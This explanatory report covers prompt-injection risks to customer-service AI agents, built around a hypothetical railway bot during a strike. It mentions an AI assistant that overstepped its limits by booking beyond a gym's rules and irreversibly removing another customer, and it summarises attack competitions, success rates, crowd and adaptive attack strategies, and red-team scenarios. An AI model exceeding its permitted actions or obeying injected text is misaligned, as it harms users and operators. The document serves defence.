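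How much a false alarm harms a user depends on what happens after the filter blocks the request. Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Fable 5's safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests. These safeguards filter for dangerous uses such as cyberattacks, not for injection, and trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. When they trigger, a less capable model answers instead, so the user still gets a reply. The railway could similarly send a blocked passenger to a plain refund form.

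### Checking what goes out

An output check examines a reply, post or tool request before it takes effect. Ordinary code can enforce exact rules, such as allowing links only to the railway's website. A second model can apply rules that require judgment, such as a ban on taking sides in the strike.

Checking an agent's output suits the defence against hacktivists, because they usually need the agent to produce something visible. If an attacker persuades a railway's social media bot to denounce the management, the denunciation has to pass the check before anyone can read it, whatever method the attacker used. A thief who wants a refund needs no unusual wording, so the check would have to cover the refund request as well as the reply.

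An output check can still miss a false statement in ordinary language. "Saturday's trains are running" is a normal post for a railway, and only a comparison with the timetable would reveal the error. A checking model may also be open to injection if the text it reads includes the attacker's words. Output checks are likely to block some legitimate replies too. An agent that repeats a passenger's complaint in order to answer it ("You say that management lied about the timetable") may look as if it is making the accusation.

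### Why political speech is hard to filter

During a rail strike, a filter that blocked the word "strike" would stop legitimate messages as well as attempts to hijack the railway's bot. One passenger may ask whether her train is running, and another may say that he supports the drivers and wants a refund. The filter would block both of them, along with someone who tells the bot to declare its support for the drivers. Airlines have the same problem when customers mention a war because it has closed an airport, and shops have it when customers mention a boycott because they want to know where a product was made.

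The filter can't block every message that expresses a political opinion either, since the second passenger expresses one and is still owed a refund. If it blocked support for the drivers more often than criticism of them, the railway would also be treating its customers unequally. The refusals could then give an activist the story they wanted. Virgin Money's chatbot got unwelcome attention just for objecting to the word "virgin", and a bot that stopped answering whenever someone named a particular country would probably get much more.

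Models have become less likely to refuse political requests. Anthropic tests this with 1,350 pairs of prompts that take opposing positions on 150 topics. Without a system prompt, Claude Mythos 5.1 refused 2.1% of them, compared with 5.1% for Mythos 5. Many of these prompts ask for persuasion or humour, so the refusal rate may be quite different for customers with refund claims. The improvement also has a drawback for operators, because a model that readily argues either side of a dispute may do so in the operator's name unless the system prompt forbids it.

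The railway would do better to let passengers mention whatever they like and restrict what the agent asserts. The agent could state the dates of the strike, the trains affected and the refund rules, and decline to judge who is right. People may still dispute its wording. For example, strikers may object if the agent blames "industrial action" for a cancellation that they attribute to management's refusal to negotiate.

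### The competition on indirect injection

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes for hijacking agents through material the agents read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Employees of several companies whose models were tested co-wrote the paper, but participants did not know which model they were attacking.

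The 41 scenarios covered agents that called tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. The attacker controlled one piece of content, such as an email or a customer review. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and left no sign of it in its final reply. Every model sometimes failed. The table includes the most and least resistant models.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded |
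|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |

More capable models were not reliably safer. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored similarly on a test of scientific knowledge, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods matter more than a model's general ability. Tool-calling agents, the kind most like the railway's support agent, were the easiest to hijack, with 4.8% of attempts succeeding.

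The researchers also reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model that could process them. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. Someone who finds a way past the best-defended model therefore has a good chance of using it on other models, though an operator's system prompt and filters could still stop it.

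Participants in the competition could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A stranger attacking the railway's agent would have to discover much of this himself, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not test multi-turn attacks or direct attacks by users. They also switched off most models' "thinking", the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which may have made some models easier to hijack.

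The requirement to hide the attack makes the figures less applicable to hacktivists, who want people to notice. About 16% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the harmful action, but only about half of those also met the other conditions. For the most resistant models, 1% to 3% of attempts produced the action. These rates for the action alone are higher, and closer to what an attacker who doesn't need secrecy could expect, although the actions were not political posts.

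### Newer figures from developers

Developers publish test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes two internal tests that use GPT-Red and one external test by Gray Swan. TechRepublic reports the internal results for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Gray Swan's results for two Claude models.

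| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks by GPT-Red, per attempt | 0.05% | 0.01% | – | – |
| Indirect attacks by GPT-Red, per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% | – | – |
| Gray Swan's indirect attacks, within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% | 5.5% | 2.0% |

The last row shows the percentage of scenarios in which at least one of 15 attempts succeeded. Astra's 8.5% therefore isn't comparable with Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.5% in the competition, which was a rate per attempt. Gray Swan tested Astra, with safeguards on, using 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 competitions. Both companies' newer models resisted far more attacks than their older ones. Comparisons between the companies are less reliable, because the Claude results may come from a different selection of attacks.

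OpenAI's internal figures need more caution because the company used the GPT-Red approach both to train Astra and to test it. A model trained this way may resist GPT-Red's kinds of attack better than different ones devised by a person. Gray Swan's test partly checks for this, but the attack goals OpenAI lists for it are data theft, destruction, system compromise and unauthorised payments, and do not include publishing a political post under an operator's name.

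*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, uses longer office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. It reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but one successful attack is enough to show that a model isn't immune.

### Attackers who adapt

Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks measures only its resistance to old methods, but a determined attacker studies the defence and adapts. Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have beaten defences whose developers had reported an attack success rate of zero. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that a standard set of attacks on an email assistant succeeded less than 1% of the time, but an automated attacker that tailored its messages to the situation succeeded 96.7% of the time.

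Results also depend on where the agent works. VentureBeat reports that one type of attack failed in all 200 attempts when Claude Opus 4.6 was writing code in a restricted environment. When the model was operating a graphical interface, the same attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. An operator therefore can't assume a good result for one product applies to another built on the same model.

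### What a low rate means after a thousand attempts

Suppose each attempt to hijack the railway's bot succeeds with probability *p*. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and if the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.1% and attackers make *n* = 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. If the success rate is ten times lower, attackers only need ten times as many attempts to have about the same chance.

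| Attempts | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

Real attempts are not independent. If the agent's defences stop one message, they will probably stop a slightly reworded copy too, so later attempts add less risk than they do in the formula. Some agents may also be much harder to hijack than others. If half of all agents have a *p* of 0.2% and the rest can't be hijacked, the average is still 0.1%, but the chance that a randomly chosen agent is hijacked within 1,000 attempts is 43% instead of 63%.

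The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in Gray Swan's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100.

Learning, by contrast, raises *p* over successive attempts, because an attacker who sees why one message failed can write a better one. In the competition, successes grew roughly in line with attempts, which suggests that participants were not running out of ideas. For some models, successes came faster once participants had found a working approach they could reuse.

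A crowd of activists matters for the same reason. A thousand supporters of the strike can make a thousand attempts in minutes while each stays under the railway's rate limit. They will probably vary their wording more than one person would, which makes the attempts more nearly independent. A larger crowd is also more likely to include a skilled attacker. In the competition, one participant wrote a family of 63 closely related attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Once such a person shares a working message, the others can send it without any skill of their own.

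A crowd needs only one success if the bot's posts are public, but crowds also have weaknesses. If everyone copies the same failed message from a group chat, a thousand attempts may be little more likely to succeed than one. And when supporters have to address the bot in public, staff can watch the attempts arrive and switch the bot off.

### Whether models will always be open to injection

In August 2025 the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote, in a passage that Willison (2025) quoted, that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks". That December, according to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian go further and argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every attack without also blocking some legitimate requests. Their example is an email asking for a travel refund and stating that the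 head of department has approved it. The argument runs as follows:

1. A useful agent has to let what it reads affect what it does.
2. Whether an action is right can depend on facts that the text can't prove, such as whether the head of department really approved the refund.
3. An attacker can write the same message that an honest person would write if those facts were true.
4. An agent with no other evidence can't tell the two messages apart.
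5. It will therefore either act on some false messages or refuse some true ones.

The first three premises are hard to deny. An agent that ignored everything passengers wrote would be useless, and anyone can claim to have an approval. The fourth applies only when the agent has no other evidence. If the railway's software looks up the approval in its own records, only the honest request succeeds. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that more context can help an agent verify claims, but point out that attackers may corrupt that context too.

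The argument would also apply to a human clerk who had only the email to go on, so it describes a limit on judging unverified claims, not a defect specific to language models. The argument is weaker for political slogans, because no fact about a passenger would make it right for the railway's bot to call the management liars. A firm rule against doing so therefore blocks almost no legitimate requests. A false report that the strike is over is a harder case, because an honest passenger might post the same words if the strike had ended.

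David C argues that models have no firm boundary between instructions and data. This applies to hacktivist slogans too, since even a plainly illegitimate instruction may sometimes get through. The strongest counterargument is that attack success rates have fallen with successive models. The Decoder reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. A weakness that attackers can almost never exploit may not matter much in practice, whatever its cause.

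That result is impressive, but it comes from the developer's own test of one kind of product, and attackers still beat the same model 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts in Gray Swan's broader test. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of everything the browser agent might meet, zero successful attacks would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios, at the usual 95% confidence level. The railway would need a much larger test, with attackers trying to make its own bot take sides in the strike, to find out whether such attacks were impossible or only rarely successful.

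## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

No test can guarantee that the railway's agent will never be misled, but the railway controls what a misled agent can do. OWASP recommends starting by limiting that. Its 2026 list, according to Infosecurity Magazine, advises designers to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to restrict what the model may do and where its output can go.

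### Least privilege and checks outside the model

Least privilege means giving a program only the powers its task requires. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the previous edition of its list, describes three ways to break this rule. An operator can give an agent functions it doesn't need, permissions wider than its task requires, or the freedom to take high-impact actions without approval.

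The railway could do all three by accident. A tool it buys to look up reservations may also be able to cancel them. The tool may connect to the database through an account that can alter every passenger's record, because that was quicker to set up. The agent may be allowed to pay any refund it judges fair, because the managers wanted fast service. The railway could instead use a read-only tool, limit the connection to one passenger's records at a time and cap automatic refunds. These limits would reduce what an attacker could achieve by fooling the model, though the model would be as easy to fool as before.

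OWASP's separate list for agents extends the idea to "least agency". As TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains, this means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks.

Ordinary software has to enforce these limits, because a hijacker who can talk the model out of one instruction can probably talk it out of another. When the agent requests a refund, the railway's refund system should check whether the logged-in passenger owns the booking, whether the train ran and whether the railway has already paid, before returning the fare to the card used to buy the ticket. A hijacker may convince the model that he deserves £500 in compensation, but the refund system never receives his argument. Meta's recovery tool had no such check on email addresses.

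The software also has to repeat the check for every request. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six security agencies from five countries, illustrates this with a hypothetical support agent. The operator adds a third-party scheduling component, gives it broad access and checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker who takes over the component can then use account functions that should need fresh permission each time, and from there reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

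David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its powers should drop to that person's. While the railway's agent handles a passenger's message, it should be able to do only what she could do herself on the website. If it then reads a public comment about her station, it should lose even those powers, because anyone could have written the comment. As a result, a passenger who asked about a broken lift and then wanted a refund might have to start a new chat. The Record notes that one solution David C mentioned would, as its author conceded, "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

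Checks outside the agent are useful even when nobody has hijacked it. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked classes at an Australian gym further ahead than the rules allowed, then removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The assistant was carrying out its user's request, but in a way the user had not approved. The gym's system evidently accepted both changes. It could have stopped them by checking the booking period and who owned each place.

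Least privilege protects money and records better than it protects a reputation. An agent with no tools can still write that the railway's managers are liars, so the railway also has to limit how much a stranger's message can influence what the agent writes.

### The customer service case in the design patterns paper

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this problem for a furniture shop's chatbot, one of ten cases to which they apply six design patterns for resisting prompt injection. The chatbot answers questions about opening hours, prices and assembly, and it can file returns, schedule installations and cancel orders. The six patterns share the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

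Planted instructions are a minor concern in the threat model, because the chatbot searches only the shop's own material and no product reviews. If one appeared there, the shop could presumably find out which employee had written it. Many real shops could not assume that their chatbots search only their own material, since Kaya and colleagues found some that drew on customers' reviews. A user might also try to return someone else's furniture. The shop can prevent that by asking for credentials before each action or by restricting each session to one customer's data.

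The main danger is therefore text that arrives through the chat. An attacker could trick a customer into pasting in a malicious prompt that makes the chatbot fetch her data and leak it through a link or an image. A user could also attempt a "screenshot attack" by getting the chatbot to write something off-topic, funny or insulting to the shop. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that the largest problem is keeping the chatbot on the subject of furniture. The railway's problem is harder because a question about the strike is on topic.

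They consider three designs:

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do | What the operator gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | A separate check decides whether a message is about furniture | Put a furniture question and an unrelated request in one message | Some honest questions, which the classifier wrongly refuses |
| Action selector | Software matches the message to a list of approved requests, runs the match and returns the result | Trigger an approved request that does not fit the message | Honest requests that the developers did not foresee |
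| Context minimisation | The model turns the message into a query, software deletes the message, and the model writes an answer from the query and its result | Get an instruction into the query, if it has room for free text | Details that the query leaves out |

The paper's overview lists the action selector and context minimisation as the patterns that apply to customer service. It does not recommend one over the other, and it generally advises combining patterns. It mentions no loss of usefulness from context minimisation for the furniture shop. The loss in the table comes from the paper's medical chatbot example, where the chatbot answers from a summary of symptoms and so misses anything else the patient wrote.

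Suppose an activist asks the railway's agent about Saturday's trains and, in the same message, tells it to call the management liars. A topic classifier might let the whole message through because half of it is about trains. An action selector would return only the Saturday timetable. With context minimisation, the software would keep only the station, the date and the type of question, so the model would write its answer without seeing the demand. Each of these fields needs a fixed format, because a free-text field such as "other comments" could contain the demand.

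The restrictions would also affect honest passengers. The action selector might be unable to tell someone whether the replacement bus takes tandem bicycles. With context minimisation, the agent couldn't answer "And the one after that?" unless the software had stored the last train discussed.

Another pattern, plan-then-execute, makes the agent commit to a list of actions before it reads any outside material. This would stop a planted comment from making the agent cancel a ticket when the passenger had asked only for train times. An activist in the chat could still manipulate the agent, because it bases its plan on the activist's message.

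Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base their argument on how each design works. They do not report attack tests or false refusal rates for the chatbot, so the railway would have to do its own testing.

### What the railway's agent may do by itself

Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They also want people, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval, which makes sense because a hijacker could persuade the agent that his request needs none. The railway might divide its agent's actions like this:

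| Action | Who must approve | Check outside the model | Can the railway undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a timetable question | Nobody | Software inserts the times from the live timetable | It can correct the answer, but the passenger may already have acted on it |
| Reading the customer's own booking | The customer, by logging in | The booking system returns only bookings on that account | No, once the details have reached the wrong person |
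| Issuing a refund | Nobody up to a set amount, staff above it | The refund system checks the owner, the train and earlier payments, and pays only the original card | Usually before the payment leaves, with difficulty afterwards |
| Changing an email address | The customer, through the old address, or staff if she has lost it | The account system waits for a code sent to the old address, or for staff to record an identity check | The address yes, but not what an intruder has read or done in the meantime |
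| Publishing a post | Staff, unless the post uses a fixed template | The publishing system rejects any text that staff have not approved | It can delete the post but not the copies |

Reading a booking is among the hardest actions to undo, although it looks harmless because it changes nothing. An activist who found out when a director was travelling could publish the details, and the railway could not make them private again.

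Refunds need less supervision than their cost suggests, because the railway can settle most claims from its own records. Even if a hijacked agent requested the same refund many times, the refund system would pay it only once.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that human approval can fail as a safeguard because tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. Approving 5,000 ordinary refunds at a minute each would take staff 83 hours, and many would probably stop reading the claims. The railway should therefore require approval only for unusual cases. It should also show the approver the fare, the train's status and recent account changes directly from its records, because a summary from a hijacked agent could be part of the attack.

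### Controls on publishing

Publishing needs a separate safeguard because the harm comes from the wording, and the railway has no record that shows whether a sentence is acceptable. OWASP recommends that an application that posts on someone's behalf ask for approval inside the publishing function, so that the agent cannot post without it.

Fixed templates give the most protection. The railway's bot could choose from sentences that staff have approved, such as "The 08:15 to [station] is cancelled. You can claim a refund here", and software would fill in the blank from the timetable. The software should never put a user's text in a blank. Even "Hello, [name]" would let an activist put a slogan in his display name and have the railway repeat it. Templates make the bot dull and unable to respond to an unusual complaint, but during a strike most passengers want to know about their trains.

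If the railway wants freer replies, it could combine several weaker controls:

- **Human approval** works for a few dozen posts a day but not for thousands.
- **A delay** of a few minutes gives staff time to stop a post, but only if someone is watching or an alert goes off.
- **A limit on repeating users' words** stops the bot from echoing a slogan. It can miss a paraphrase or a translation.
- **A labelled bot account**, separate from the press office's account, makes readers less likely to take a strange post for company policy. It does little to prevent ridicule.
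- **A stop switch** ends the incident sooner. It should withdraw the bot's permission to post and cancel posts that are waiting, without relying on the agent to obey.

Tay is a useful test of these controls because it posted about 100 tweets a minute. If approving each tweet took ten seconds, Microsoft would have needed about 17 people working constantly. A ten-minute delay would have held back about 1,000 tweets at a time, which would have helped only if an alert had flagged the abusive ones. People already knew Tay was a bot, so labeling it as one would not have helped.

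Limiting Tay's ability to repeat users' words would have helped most, because the repeat function probably produced most of the abuse. Stopping Tay sooner would have been the next most useful measure, since each hour saved would have prevented about 6,000 tweets. Restricting Tay to templated replies would have prevented the whole incident, but it would not have suited a bot that Microsoft had built to chat.

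The limit on repeating users' text would not have helped with Grok's replies about "white genocide" in May 2025, because users had not supplied those words. An alert for replies unrelated to the question could have caught the problem early, and requiring a second person to approve changes to the system prompt might have prevented it. The railway therefore needs controls on both users' text and employees' edits to the system prompt.

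### Testing before a political event

The agencies' joint guidance recommends red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but it does not discuss elections or public statements. The railway would have to write its own political scenarios. Before the strike, testers could try to make the agent:

- say who is to blame for the strike, or insult a named director or union leader
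- announce that the strike is over, or that cancelled trains are running
- repeat a political claim from a comment planted on a test page
- treat a passenger who supports the drivers differently from one who criticises them

They should also ask ordinary questions that mention the strike, to check that passengers still get answers. An embassy might test questions about a war in the same way, and an election office might test false claims about polling hours.

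Testers should use a private copy of the agent with the same model, system prompt and tools, connected to invented bookings. They should ask each question many times, because a model's output varies. If a fault appears independently in 1% of conversations, 20 attempts will miss it 82% of the time, and 300 attempts will miss it 5% of the time. The railway should also repeat the tests after every change to the model or prompt, since DPD blamed an update for its chatbot's insults.

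### Alerts, logs and the authority to stop the agent

An attacker will probably need several attempts, so David C suggests watching for failed tool calls, which may reveal an attack early. The railway could set alerts for a sudden rise in rejected refund requests, a post that names a politician, or many replies that contain the same unusual phrase.

The agencies also recommend restricting an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. The railway's bot could reply only from templates until an employee has reviewed the alert. An activist might set off the alert deliberately, but passengers would still get train times.

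The logs should record the model's full input and output and every tool call. The agencies advise preventing agents from writing to the logs and having a person review any request to delete log records, because a hijacked agent might otherwise erase the evidence. Logs also create a privacy risk, since passengers type in travel plans and sometimes medical details. The railway should therefore restrict read access to the logs and delete old ones on a schedule, except those it needs for an investigation.

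Someone on every shift should have the authority to switch the agent off without first asking the press office. The Instagram defacements of 2026 happened on a Sunday evening, when many press offices are closed. The duty manager should be able to stop the agent's posts, remove its refund tool or close the chat, depending on the problem. A manager who can only switch off everything may hesitate, because thousands of passengers are using the chat.

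### Recovery and what to tell the public

After stopping the agent and saving the evidence, staff should list every action it took during the incident and reverse the wrong ones. They may also have to remove planted text, including any copy the agent stored, and restore an earlier system prompt. The agencies recommend keeping old versions for this purpose. They also advise operators deploying a new agent to increase its access and independence in stages. The railway could restart its agent the same way, beginning with timetable answers and leaving public posts until last.

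The public needs the correct information before an explanation. The railway's first statement might read: "At 9.10 our automated account posted that Saturday's trains are running normally. This is false. We have removed the post and paused the account. The strike timetable on our website is correct." Staff could publish this within minutes because they don't need to know the cause first.

The railway should not write "we were hacked", let alone blame strike supporters, until it has checked its own instructions to the agent and recent edits. In July 2025, Musk blamed users for Grok's posts, but days later xAI blamed its own instructions. A later statement can explain what happened, how many people it affected and what has changed. If passengers' data leaked, the railway may also be legally required to notify them and the regulator.

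### What official guidance is based on

The official bodies largely agree on how to limit the harm. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wants designers to focus more on constraining the system's actions with ordinary software than on keeping malicious text away from the model. The joint guidance, which the centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helped write, adds human approval for high-impact actions and tested recovery plans. OWASP gives detailed advice on limiting tools and permissions.

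The sources differ over how much an agent should do. The joint guidance tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this would rule out refunds and email address changes, although the document also describes controls for high-stakes actions. OWASP accepts high-impact actions if a person approves them. David C leaves the decision to the operator, but adds that a language model may be the wrong choice if the system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

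NIST has been slower to give specific advice on agents. It has proposed sets of security controls for single-agent and multi-agent systems. According to CIO Dive, NIST also gave companies, researchers and the public 60 days to submit examples, case studies and recommendations, which suggests that it was still looking for evidence.

OWASP has the most data, but it covers risks rather than remedies. ReversingLabs, a software security company, reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents for its 2026 list of risks and found 6,639 with enough detail to classify. This record counted for a quarter of each ranking, and practitioners' votes counted for the rest. Excessive agency, the risk that least privilege addresses, rose from sixth place to third. In the announcement by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls it the risk on which expert judgement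 and the incident record agree most clearly. This supports treating powerful agents as dangerous, but a count of incidents can't show which limits would have prevented them.

The joint guidance is based more on judgement. Its scenarios are invented, and the agencies acknowledge that current methods of testing agents only partly reflect real conditions. They have good reason to recommend least privilege, which has a long record in other software. Checks outside the model also need little statistical support, since a refund system that pays only the original card will do so whatever the model writes. The advice on alerts and human approval is less certain because it depends on people noticing a problem in time.

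OWASP has also taken over the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help operators enforce limits while an agent is running. OWASP announced this only in September 2026, so there has been little time to see whether the standard reduces harm.

### Whether the limits cancel out the savings

Until testing and standards mature, the agencies advise putting resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They accept that every approval and delay uses up some of the staff time an operator may have bought the agent to save.

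Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that limits could make AI systems less secure as well as less capable, because a system needs freedom to find and repair its own weaknesses. He also fears that companies will respond to OWASP's advice by adding more and more approval steps, and would prefer them to detect failures quickly and correct the cause. His first argument hardly applies to a refund agent, which doesn't need to repair itself. The second is a fair warning, but a company can't take back a post that thousands of people have copied, however quickly it detects the failure.

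The main reply to the objection is that most requests don't require the agent to have dangerous powers. Suppose the railway gets 10,000 requests on a strike day. Of these, 9,000 are about trains, refund rules or the passenger's own booking, and 800 are ordinary refunds that the refund system can check. The other 200 need a member of staff and, at ten minutes each, would take 33 hours of staff time, compared with 1,667 hours if staff handled all 10,000. These proportions are invented, but the railway could find the real ones in its records before deciding which powers to give the agent.

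This reply is weaker when the agent's purpose is to use the dangerous power, as with Meta's account recovery tool. The operator then has to pay for reliable identity checks or accept a higher risk.

Some savings don't require an agent. The agencies suggest considering whether to simplify or drop a repetitive task before giving it to an AI system. The railway has records of which trains it cancelled and which cards paid for the tickets, so it could refund those passengers automatically, before they open the chat.
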